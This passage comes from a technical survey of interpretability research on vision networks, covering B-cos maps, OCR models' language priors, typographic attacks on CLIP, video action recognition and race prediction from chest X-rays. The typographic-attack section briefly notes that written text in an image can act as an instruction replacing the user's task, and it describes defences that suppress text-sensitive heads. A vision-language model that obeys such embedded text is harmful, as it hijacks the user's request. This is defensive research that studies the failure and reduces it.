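The same output is also a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights |cos θ|^(B − 1) · w that depend on the picture. The layers combine into a single weighted sum of the pixels, so each pixel's exact contribution to the score is its weight times its value. An ordinary ReLU network can be written the same way, apart from a constant, but people can usually make little sense of its weights. B-cos weights, drawn as a colour picture, often look like the object. The network also receives each pixel's three colour values in inverted form, so black pixels can contribute.

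Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine photographs from different classes. Almost all the positive contributions to a class fell on the correct photograph, a better result than with Grad-CAM, LIME or integrated gradients.

As with integrated gradients, these contributions don't show what would happen if a pixel changed. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights of 1 and 0, and inputs of 3 and 4 has an input length of 5 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The second input contributes 0 because its weight is 0, but if that input drops from 4 to 0, the output rises to 3.

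The advantage is also less clear on medical images. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compared maps with the areas marked as diseased. In one set of results, the average overlap (IoU) was 15.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network, 1.6% for the standard B-cos map and 4.6% for the best of the new variants. On another measure of location, that variant scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (16.2 against 14.1). Neither measure tests whether a map is faithful.

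### Whether explainable designs cost accuracy

The designers compared their networks with ordinary ones from the same period. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For BagNet, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

| Design | Test | Ordinary network | Explainable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | 90.1 (VGG-16) | 87.6 |
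| ProtoPNet, based on ResNet-34 | Birds | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPNet, based on VGG-19 | Birds | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Birds | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Concept bottleneck, trained in sequence | Birds | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| B-cos DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 74.4 | 73.3 |

Most of the losses in accuracy are small, and longer training closed the gap for the B-cos network. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 pictures a second against 570 for ResNet-50, and B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to run and train than ordinary ones.

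These results seem to support Rudin, but some of the accuracy comes from weakening the explanation. Joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the concept bottleneck, but it also lets the class labels reshape the concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to their patch-based model, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while the accuracy of the concepts fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

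The 2026 audit's results for birds show the same tension. A jointly trained bottleneck scored 72.6%, while a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score, reached 76.9%. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

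*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 72.09% with 16 concepts and 73.75% with 112, using a "zero-leakage protocol" that trains the concepts before the classifier. That name is too strong, because the ResNet-50 in the audit also learned its concepts without the classifier, and its scores still revealed the species 72% of the time.

Many people would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations. Participants in the study by Kim, Meister and colleagues wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. But explanations also made wrong answers convincing, so this preference is weak evidence that the explanations were worth the lost accuracy.

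The approach has worked best where experts already use named signs to reach the answer. Koh and colleagues used ten such signs, including bone spurs and narrowed joints, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. On a four-level scale, the typical error was 0.418 for the jointly trained bottleneck and 0.441 for an ordinary network. A bottleneck trained in sequence needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. In a simulation that involved no radiologist, replacing two predicted signs with the true values cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

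Each knee X-ray also had its own concept labels, which avoids the main fault in the bird data. The 2026 audit covered only birds, so the next step would be to hide the bone spur in a knee X-ray and see whether the score for bone spurs falls.

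## Networks that read text

Networks that read text, a task usually called optical character recognition (OCR), must produce strings of any length. They cannot pick one label from a fixed list, as an image classifier does, because no list could contain every possible line of print. Most OCR networks use one of two designs.

### Reading in narrow strips

*An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) introduced the classic design. The network takes a picture of a single word, scaled to a height of 32 pixels. Convolution and pooling turn the picture into a row of frames, each a list of numbers describing one narrow vertical strip. A recurrent layer then passes information along the row in both directions, which helps the network tell apart ambiguous letters such as "i" and "l" by comparing their heights. For each frame, the network outputs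 a probability for every character and for a "blank", meaning no character.

A wide letter covers several frames, so the frames don't match the letters one to one. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced the solution, known as CTC. CTC merges repeated characters, then deletes the blanks. With hyphens for blanks, `--hh-e-l-ll-oo--` becomes "hello". Without a blank between the two l's, the result would be "helo".

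Many sequences of frame labels give the same text, so the probability of a text is a sum over all of them:

P(text) = Σ p(1) · p(2) · … · p(T)

Here T is the number of frames, and p(t) is the probability of the sequence's label at frame t. Suppose there are two frames, with a probability of 0.6 for "a" in the first and 0.5 in the second, and a blank otherwise:

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
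|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | nothing |

The text "a" can arise in three ways, with a total probability of 0.8. Training raises this total for the correct text, so nobody has to mark where each letter is. With 100 frames and 50 letters there are about 10⁴⁰ sequences, but *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains how a program can compute the sum quickly by merging partial sequences.

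Taking the most probable label in each frame can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in each of two frames the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has a probability of 0.4. The most probable label is then the blank in both frames, which gives an empty output with a probability of 0.36. But the output "a" can come from an "a" in both frames or in either one, so its total probability is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. An explanation of only the most probable label in each frame would therefore leave out most of the probability.

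### The language prior

Given the picture, CTC treats the label in each frame as independent of the others. Engineers often add a separate language model, which scores how likely a text is whatever the picture shows. Apart from a bonus for length, the combined score is

score = P(text given image) · P(text)^α

Suppose a page contains the misprint "prbolem". From the image alone, the program scores "prbolem" at 0.9 and "problem" at 0.1, but the language model scores them at 0.0001 and 0.01. With α = 1, the combined scores are 0.00009 and 0.001, so the program corrects the misprint. With α = 0.3, they are about 0.057 and 0.025, so the program keeps it.

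This expectation of likely letters and words is the language prior. When it comes from a separate model, anyone can set α to 0 and see what the image supports without it. But a network can also learn its own prior from the words in its training data. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition* that every method they studied did at least somewhat worse on words outside its vocabulary.

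In the newer design, the prior is much stronger and has no separate setting. An image encoder turns the page into vision tokens, each a list of numbers, and a language model writes the text from them. It writes one text token at a time, usually a word or part of one, and each depends on the image and on everything written so far:

P(text given image) = Π P(y(t) given image, y(1), …, y(t − 1))

Wei, Sun and Li (2025) built one such network, DeepSeek-OCR, to find out how few vision tokens a page of text needs. In its Base mode, the encoder cuts a 1024×1024-pixel image into 4,096 patches, and convolutional layers reduce these to 256 tokens. The language model has three billion weights, of which it uses about 570 million at a time. Wei and colleagues reported 97% precision for pages with up to ten times as many text tokens as vision tokens, and about 60% at twenty times.

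### Heat maps for a string of characters

A heat map explains one output, but a network that reads text produces many. Ty and Atienza (2023), in *Scene Text Recognition Models Explainability Using Local Features*, found that averaging these outputs into a single score gave erratic maps, which often highlighted areas far from the text and missed the letters. Their method, STRExp, makes one map per character and averages these with the map for the whole word.

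Ty and Atienza tested the maps by removing the regions marked as most important first and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Across six models that read text in photographs, accuracy usually fell faster with STRExp than with any of eleven older methods. This comparison favours STRExp because it builds on whichever older method did best by the same measure. Ty and Atienza also prefer maps that highlight the text itself, which a simple edge detector could do. If a model identifies a smudged letter from its neighbours, a faithful map should highlight the neighbours.

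In *OrigamiNet*, Yousef and Bishop (2020) trained a convolutional network to unfold a handwritten page into one long line, which CTC then decodes. They trained it without giving it the positions of the lines of writing. They then used integrated gradients to map which parts of the page influenced each character, and marked the centre of each map on the page. The marks fell into neat rows that matched the lines, so the network had learned to separate them.

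Like other heat maps, these show where the evidence is but not how the network recognises a letter. The maps for blanks and repeated labels were spread over the page and uninformative, so Yousef and Bishop left them out. A black baseline gives black pixels no credit and produced much blurrier maps, so they used a white one.

When a language model writes the text, a pixel can affect a word directly, or it can change an earlier word in a way that makes this one more likely. A heat map that holds the earlier words fixed misses the second effect. Even a map that covered both would leave out the language prior, which comes from training rather than from the image.

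Researchers also look for the parts of the network that do the reading. Attention layers consist of several heads, each with its own weights that determine which positions it takes information from. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified "OCR heads" that attend mainly to the text in a picture, and showed that changing their attention could improve answers about that text. It proposed that these heads are distinct from those that copy text from a written prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found instead that the two sets overlap in the Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL models. Training a model specifically for OCR kept most of the same heads but changed how much each contributed. Reading a page may therefore be largely copying, but this doesn't explain how the model recognises the letters it copies.

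### DeepSeek-OCR without help from language

The simplest way to expose a language prior is to print nonsensical text and check whether the network still reads it correctly. Liang, Ying and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-OCR in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), using the text of 112 English pages. In one test they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". In others they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in 10% of the words. Finally, they replaced every word with random letters in mixed upper and lower case. The table gives the average precision in per cent.

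| Text on the page | Tiny (64 vision tokens) | Small (100) | Base (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The study's headline result, a fall from about 90% to 20%, applies only to the Tiny mode on random letters. Some of the errors clearly came from the prior, as when the network turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "Squeaker" into "Square".

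Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". If the image narrowed each letter to two candidates, a reader would get about half the letters in a random string right. A five-letter English word would have 32 possible spellings, usually only one of them a real word, so the reader would get nearly all such words right. The reader would still need the image, because knowing English doesn't tell anyone what is on a particular page.

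The Tiny mode also shrinks the page to 512×512 pixels. A page of 1,000 text tokens has roughly 4,000 characters, which leaves about 65 pixels for each, including margins and the gaps between lines. Random letters at that size would be hard for anyone to read. The Base result is more informative, because each character gets four times as many pixels and the network still scored only 61.7%.

Liang and colleagues tested eleven other systems on the ordinary and random pages. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that finds the pieces of text and then recognises them separately, fell only from 94% on ordinary pages to 90% on random ones. Newer designs generally lost far more. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion weights fell from 99% to 57%, although MonkeyOCR-3B fell only from 97% to 80%. The evidence on traditional systems comes from PaddleOCR alone, because MinerU, the other traditional system tested, treated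 each page as a single block and scored below 10% even on ordinary text.

Two of the study's other conclusions have simpler explanations. DeepSeek-OCR correctly answered only about 20% of four-option questions about the pages, which Liang and colleagues attribute to compression destroying the meaning. But it scored only 27.7% when given the text itself, so it is bad at answering questions even without compression. It also failed completely on pages of more than about 8,500 to 10,500 tokens, depending on the mode. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the density of the text, but DeepSeek-OCR was built for sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the pages may have been too long for its language model.

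### Later readers

Later studies found the same weakness in other text-reading models. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested five vision-language models, including DeepSeek-OCR, on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled the characters as much as their test allowed, the models' character error rates rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for two traditional text-reading systems. The researchers point out that the models may have been correcting the text or just struggling with unfamiliar sequences.

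To separate these explanations, the researchers compared each token's probability in the Greek transcriptions with and without the image. When olmOCR-2 wrote a wrong but real word, the image had usually contributed less than when the model confused similar-looking letters, which suggests that it was guessing. For the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, the image had contributed more to the wrong words than to the letter confusions. The same kind of mistake can therefore have different causes, and the cause can't be identified from the transcription alone.

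Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 readers on clearly printed pages in which they had changed about 5% of the characters. They scrambled words, replaced letters with similar-looking ones, or replaced whole words with random letters. The table covers six readers on English pages. The last column gives the share of misread scrambled words for which the reader wrote the original word.

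| Reader | Type | Largest rise in word error rate (points) | Errors that restored the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General model | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General model | 2.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR model | 2.5 | 14 |
| olmOCR-2 | OCR model | 3.4 | 59 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General model | 6.9 | 46 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of each model's language prior, but they did not measure it. Gemini-3-Flash is a counterexample. It is a general model but did as well as traditional OCR, so a strong language model can evidently copy misprints faithfully. Part of the problem may be that the models were not asked for an exact copy. Telling two Qwen models not to correct anything removed roughly 30% to 50% of the added errors but slightly increased their errors on ordinary text.

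Scrambling some words on a page also made Qwen3-VL-4B misread more of the intact ones, raising its error rate on them from 0.40% to 2.93%. A person checking only the odd-looking words would miss these errors.

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues examined the same model's activations as it read one highlighted word on each of 500 pages. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words to their correct spelling but no random strings, which have no correct spelling. Of the 20 restored words, 19 came from the quarter of cases in which the last layer's activations were most similar to those for the correct spelling. They conclude that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites a word. But the last layer prepares the output, so its activations should be similar whenever the model is about to write the same word. They did not try changing the activations and observing the output, which would be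 a better test.

### Fluent transcriptions of words that are not there

Errors from the language prior are hard to notice because they look like correct text. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested text-reading systems on 175 scanned pages from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Names are especially important in this archive because investigators use it to identify victims.

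Vision-language models did best on the usual measure, the character error rate (CER), which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of characters on the page. The best model, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional reader. DeepSeek-OCR-2 scored 6.2%.

However, the models added names to lists and replaced people and countries with others, often where the print was legible. Such changes barely affect the error rate. Turning "Uruguay" into "Paraguay" takes three edits, or 0.15% of a page of 2,000 characters. A traditional text-recognition system that misreads three letters in three different words gets the same error rate, but its mistakes are usually easier to spot.

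The models had instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible, but on a patch with no readable text, most of them wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words didn't come from the image. This also suggests a simple check, in which a person runs several models and examines the places where they disagree. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but no counts, so it's unclear how often a historian would encounter one.

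Training can make a network more likely to decline to answer when it can't read the text. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) rewarded a model for doing so when the text was too damaged, and the model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on a test of answers free from invented text. This training helps with damaged print, but it doesn't stop the model from changing a legible name.

Adjusting the balance between image and prior after training has proved unreliable. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried M3ID, which uses the model's predictions without the image to give more weight to what the image supports. It lowered the error rates of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. The newer design still has no adjustment as reliable as setting α to 0.

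### Classifiers misled by written labels

Surrounding words can lead a text-reading network to override the letters on the page, and written words can also lead an image classifier to misidentify an object. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers in 2021, when they stuck handwritten labels on objects and CLIP identified the objects as whatever was written on the labels. In SCAM, a later test of 99 vision-language models, such labels reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

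The captions in CLIP's training data often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front. Reading is therefore useful in training, and nothing in the training requires the network to keep what it reads separate from what it sees. *QuISE* (2026) cites work from 2022 that traced the errors to the image encoder mixing written and visual concepts in this way. It also describes attacks on vision-language models in which text in a picture acts as an instruction and replaces the user's task.

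This is one of the few failures that researchers have traced to particular components and then reduced by changing them. The circuits for written labels described earlier are one example of this tracing. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the parts of CLIP that are sensitive to text, without further training. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds the attention heads responsible without labelled examples. Across five versions of CLIP, its changes improved accuracy on pictures with misleading labels by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general image recognition by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) made similar changes to the image encoders of larger vision-language models, which then answered questions about such pictures more accurately.

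The fix suits tasks in which the writing is irrelevant. But if two bottles of different medicines differ only in their labels, suppressing the heads that read the labels would presumably make the network worse at telling them apart. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether the network should use the text.

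## Networks that recognise actions in video

A network for action recognition takes a short clip and picks a label such as "push-ups" or "playing the flute". More than one cue can lead to the same label. Someone in a pool is probably swimming, so a network could choose "swimming" from a single frame without using any movement.

### How time enters the computation

A clip of 16 colour frames, each 224×224 pixels, contains 2.4 million numbers, 16 times as many as a single picture. 3D convolution is one way to process them. Each filter covers several frames as well as several rows and columns. The network in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2015), known as C3D, uses 3×3×3 filters. On a colour clip, such a filter has 81 weights, compared with 27 for a 3×3 filter on a colour picture. With 3×3×3 filters, the mid-sized layer described earlier would grow from 590,000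 weights to nearly 1.8 million, and its 116 million multiplications would become about 5.5 billion over 16 frames.

A filter of this kind can detect motion, but it doesn't have to. Here are two filters that cover a row of three pixels over three frames:

```
           motion filter             position filter
           left  middle  right       left  middle  right
frame 1      1      0     -1           1      0      1
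frame 2      0      0      0           0      0      0
frame 3     -1      0      1           1      0      1
```

If a dot of brightness 1 moves from left to right over a black background of brightness 0, both filters give 1 + 1 = 2. If the dot moves from right to left, the motion filter gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the dot stays still, the motion filter gives 0. The position filter gives 2 for movement in either direction, and also for a dot that stays on the left. Training can produce either kind of filter, depending on which lowers the loss.

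Two-stream networks receive motion as a direct input. A separate program first computes the optical flow, an estimate of how far the content of each pixel moves, horizontally and vertically, from one frame to the next. One stream processes ordinary frames, the other processes the flow, and the network combines their results. Suzuki, Itazuri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Spatiotemporal 3D Convolution with Video Order Self Supervision*, cite an accuracy of 98.0% for such a network on UCF101, a collection of videos showing 101 actions, against 95.6% for ordinary frames alone. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) argues that gains from optical flow reflect which actions a collection contains, rather than how much motion matters in general. The ranking of networks changed when it considered only actions that require information about time to recognise.

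Video transformers cut the clip into blocks, typically 16×16 pixels and two frames deep. V-JEPA 2, a recent video network, turns 64 frames of 256×256 pixels into 8,192 blocks, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026). A single picture of that size has 256 patches, so the clip has 32 times as many pieces. If every block can take in information from every other, the network has to process 1,024 times as many pairs.

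### Freezing the clip

To test whether C3D needs motion, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, removed the motion by giving the network a single frame repeated 16 times. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101, and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics, a collection of about 306,000 videos of 400 actions.

These drops exaggerate the importance of motion, because a frozen clip is unlike anything in the training data and the chosen frame may miss the action. Huang and colleagues addressed the first problem by training a second network to expand one frame into a 16-frame clip, with artificial movement meant to produce activations in C3D like those from a real clip. This network had no information about how the person in the test clip actually moved. The researchers addressed the second problem by trying different frames and keeping the one that led to C3D's most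 confident answer.

With both corrections, accuracy was only 6 percentage points below the original on UCF101 and 5 points below on Kinetics. The difference was less than one point for about 40% of actions in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics. C3D could recognise "walking with dog" without the real movement, presumably because the dog was visible, but it needed the movement to recognise push-ups and juggling.

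The experiment shows that the real movement added little to what a well-chosen frame already implied. It may slightly underestimate motion's role, since choosing the best frame raised accuracy by about 4 points on each collection and could have hidden some of the loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that C3D had not learned to use motion for the actions that lost no accuracy. That goes too far, because the invented clips also contain movement, and C3D may respond to it.

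### Videos chosen to need motion

If a network can label most videos from the scenery, training does little to make it learn about movement. The Something-Something collection makes scenery much less useful. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the collection. Most labelled collections recorded only high-level concepts, and the researchers wanted videos that would require common sense about the physical world. The classes are caption templates, such as "Picking [something] up", where "[something]" might be a shoe. The second version, SSv2, has about 220,000 clips and 174 templates.

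Recognising a shoe doesn't help much with these labels, because people can pick up, push or drop almost anything. Some templates also differ only in the order of events. If a clip of a cup moving from left to right is played backwards, the cup appears to move from right to left, although the frames are the same.

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) tested whether such videos change what networks learn. They call information static if a single frame contains it, and dynamic if it can only be found across several frames. To separate the two, they made pairs of clips. In a dynamic pair, the same video appears in two artistic styles, so the movement matches but the colours and textures differ. In a static pair, the style is the same but the frames are in a different, random order.

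They then measured how strongly each unit's activations for one clip of a pair correlated with its activations for the other. If r(d) is a layer's correlation for dynamic pairs and r(s) its correlation for static pairs, its dynamic score is

exp(r(d)) / ( exp(r(d)) + exp(r(s)) + exp(1) )

The last term stands for pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1. The static score has exp(r(s)) in the numerator instead. The table gives both scores, in per cent, for the last layer of two networks. SlowOnly takes every eighth frame of a clip, and FastOnly takes every second frame. Diving48 is a collection of diving videos.

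| Training videos | SlowOnly, dynamic | SlowOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 21.4 | 38.4 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Diving48 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| SSv2 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 31.6 | 21.9 |

Kowal and colleagues describe these scores as percentages of units, which is misleading because a layer with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would still get a dynamic score of 16%. Working backwards from the formula gives SlowOnly correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic pairs after training on Kinetics, and 0.71 and 0.62 after training on SSv2. The training videos therefore made a bigger difference than the scores suggest.

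The design of the network also affected its dynamic score. Among networks trained on Kinetics, most with 3D filters scored about the same as a network with ordinary 2D filters. SlowFast, which joins a slow and a fast stream, scored higher. Its fast stream held much more dynamic information and passed some of it to the slow one, without using optical flow.

The result for Diving48 is surprising because its creators meant recognising its dives to require information about motion. The dives can differ by a single rotation. Kowal and colleagues therefore retrained both networks on clips with shuffled frames. Accuracy dropped fairly little on Kinetics and Diving48 but more on SSv2. Shuffling leaves every pose in the clip, so a network may be able to identify a dive from its poses, whatever their order.

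A network may not need to measure motion to predict a label that describes it. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trained linear probes to read the direction of an object's motion from the activations of several networks. The probe was right 98.8% of the time for V-JEPA, a video network, and 97.4% for SigLIP, an image network. The object's position at the first time step was enough to solve the task, perhaps because an object that moves right tends to start on the left. The two networks differed more when a probe predicted the direction of time, with accuracies of 80.8% for V-JEPA and 65.3% for SigLIP.

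### Heat maps in space and time

Most heat-map methods extend easily to video. Grad-CAM can produce a map for each frame, and Saliency Tubes turn the activations of the last 3D convolutional layer into a map with a time dimension. Other methods search across all frames for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the label.

Such maps do not show whether a filter depends on movement, as the two toy filters illustrate. When the dot moves from left to right, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives both filters the same map, with a score of 1 for the left pixel in the first frame and 1 for the right pixel in the third. The map correctly shows where and when the evidence occurred, but one filter responds to rightward movement and the other would respond equally to a dot that stood still.

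In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) try to separate the two kinds of evidence. Their example is a kitchen robot that recognises "put down plate". A network that relies on the plate's appearance may fail when a hand covers the plate, while one that relies on the downward movement may fail when someone puts down something else. An ordinary map doesn't show which failure to expect.

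Their method finds two masks for each clip. The "where" mask gives every pixel in every frame a value a between 0 and 1, and the program mixes the pixel with a blurred copy:

new pixel = a · original + (1 − a) · blurred

The "when" mask turns whole frames on or off. The program replaces each "off" frame with a copy of the nearest "on" frame, which stops the movement but keeps the objects visible. It then adjusts both masks to preserve the network's noun ("plate") and verb ("put down") while keeping as little of the clip as possible.

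When Vasu and colleagues removed the parts that each method had marked as important, the network's confidence usually fell fastest with their masks, which were also about a fifth the size of those from the strongest competing method. However, the method does not cleanly separate "where" from "when". The verb influenced the "where" mask nearly as strongly as the noun did, and the noun influenced the "when" mask slightly more than the verb did. SSv2 has no separate nouns and verbs, so there the method favours frames with a lot of optical flow, which builds in an assumption about what the network uses. The "when" mask also has only one value per frame, so it can show that the third second mattered, but not whether the network relied on the movement of the plate or of the hand.

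### Concepts that last longer than a frame

Concept discovery looks for patterns that recur across many videos. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) divides a layer's activations into connected regions of space and time, then groups similar regions from different videos. A person looks at each group and decides what it represents. In a network that tracks hidden objects, the groups in early layers were based on position, some in middle layers represented containers and collisions, and some in late layers followed objects while they were out of sight.

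To find out which concepts mattered, they removed large random sets of concepts thousands of times and averaged the effect for each one. Removing concepts one at a time would not have worked, because other parts of the network made up for the loss. They also ranked the attention heads of an action classifier this way and deleted the least important ones. This cut the classifier's computation by a third and raised its accuracy by 4.3%, so the ranking evidently captured something real about the network.

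When sparse autoencoders are applied to video, their features can switch on and off from frame to frame. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a TopK autoencoder to DINOv2's activations for the frames of SSv2 clips. At each position it kept only the 64 strongest of 6,144 features, so a tiny change between frames could push a feature out of the top 64. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. The correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and the next averaged 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original activations.

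Dokme and Vishwanath raised this to 0.462 by rewarding the autoencoder for using the same features in neighbouring frames, but the share of variation it could reconstruct fell from 45% to 28%. Steadier features are easier to follow, though the reward may also smooth over real changes in the network's activity. Another reason for caution is that a classifier using the autoencoder's features named the action correctly 19.7% of the time with learned directions and 19.6% with random ones. Learned directions were much better only at reconstructing the activations.

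### Inside recent video networks

Newer networks seem to depend on changes over time much more than C3D did. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested several of them on MVP, a set of questions about pairs of nearly identical videos. A probe on V-JEPA 2 answered correctly for both videos in 94% of pairs. The figure fell to 64% with shuffled frames and 22% with a single frame. Scenery is less helpful for answering these questions than for predicting the labels in Kinetics, so the choice of test explains part of the difference.

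Networks of the same generation also vary. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared each network's representation of a video with its representation of a still video made from one frame. On a scale where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction, the similarity was 0.86 for VideoPrism but only 0.34 for V-JEPA 2. Missing motion may not be the only cause of the low figure, because a still video may be as unfamiliar to these networks as it was to C3D.

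In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where information about motion appears. They made videos of a rolling ball and trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The probes could predict the ball's speed from early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the networks. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes.

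Some attention heads in these layers take information mainly from nearby positions and frames. When Joseph and colleagues blocked this short-range attention, a probe could explain only 14% of the variation in direction, down from 97%. Accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones fell from 78% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%, but accuracy on ImageNet photographs barely changed. Accuracy on SSv2 did not show the same jump a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues suggest that single frames or brief movements may be enough to recognise the action in many of its clips, which would make even SSv2 an imperfect test of motion.

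The activations encoded the direction of motion across 40 to 50 dimensions. Changing all of these dimensions together brought the direction of motion read by the probes to within half a degree of the target, while changing only one left it more than 80 degrees away. Describing one unit or one direction in activation space at a time would therefore miss most of this representation. The test doesn't show that later layers use all those dimensions, because probes both supplied the dimensions to change and measured the result.

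*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) also found that short-range attention matters in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The study ranked each of the model's 384 attention heads by the average drop in accuracy when that head was switched off as part of a random quarter of the heads. Switching off the top-ranked quarter lowered accuracy on ten SSv2 actions by 34.3 percentage points. Switching off the quarter whose attention spanned the shortest distances across the picture lowered it by 43.6 points, even though many of those heads ranked low individually.

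Yang and colleagues then replaced the short-range heads' attention with fixed weights that depended only on how far apart two positions were in space and time. This recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and 75% in a similar test on the heads with the shortest reach in time. A fixed weighting of nearby positions and frames is very close to a 3D convolution, which means that much of what these heads do is simpler than their design allows. It is still unclear what the network computes from their output.

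Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, tried to trace a circuit in a video transformer trained on Kinetics, using one clip of a bowling strike and one of a gutter ball. The network labelled both clips "bowling", but its activations for the two differed increasingly from the middle layers onwards. Blanking the 10% of blocks that contributed most to the label lowered its score in the strike clip only from 17.0 to 16.7, so the label did not depend on the ball hitting the pins.

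Chereddy then copied the activations of one component at a time from the strike clip into the gutter clip. Copying an attention layer reproduced 38% to 54% of the final difference, and copying an MLP, the part of each layer that processes blocks separately, reproduced 42% to 60%. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs combine it into the concept of success. The support for this division is weak, because the ranges overlap and attention had the larger effect in one layer. With only two clips, the difference may also have nothing to do with success. A probe separated the clips perfectly from the first layer on, but Chereddy rightly dismissed this result because any difference in the background would be enough to separate them. The same objection applies to the circuit until someone repeats the experiment on many pairs of clips.

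## Two unexpected abilities: race from X-rays and sex from retinas

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Experts could do neither, so nobody had a list of cues to check the networks against. This makes the two abilities harder to investigate than a network's recognition of a bowling strike, because researchers know what a strike looks like.

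### Race from chest X-rays

Radiologists widely assumed that X-rays do not reveal race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks such as ResNet-34 on three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, and used patients' self-reported race. The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even on collections they had not been trained on. Other networks, which distinguished only Black and White patients, reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

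To find the cause, the researchers listed known differences between the groups and tested how well each predicted race without the image.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
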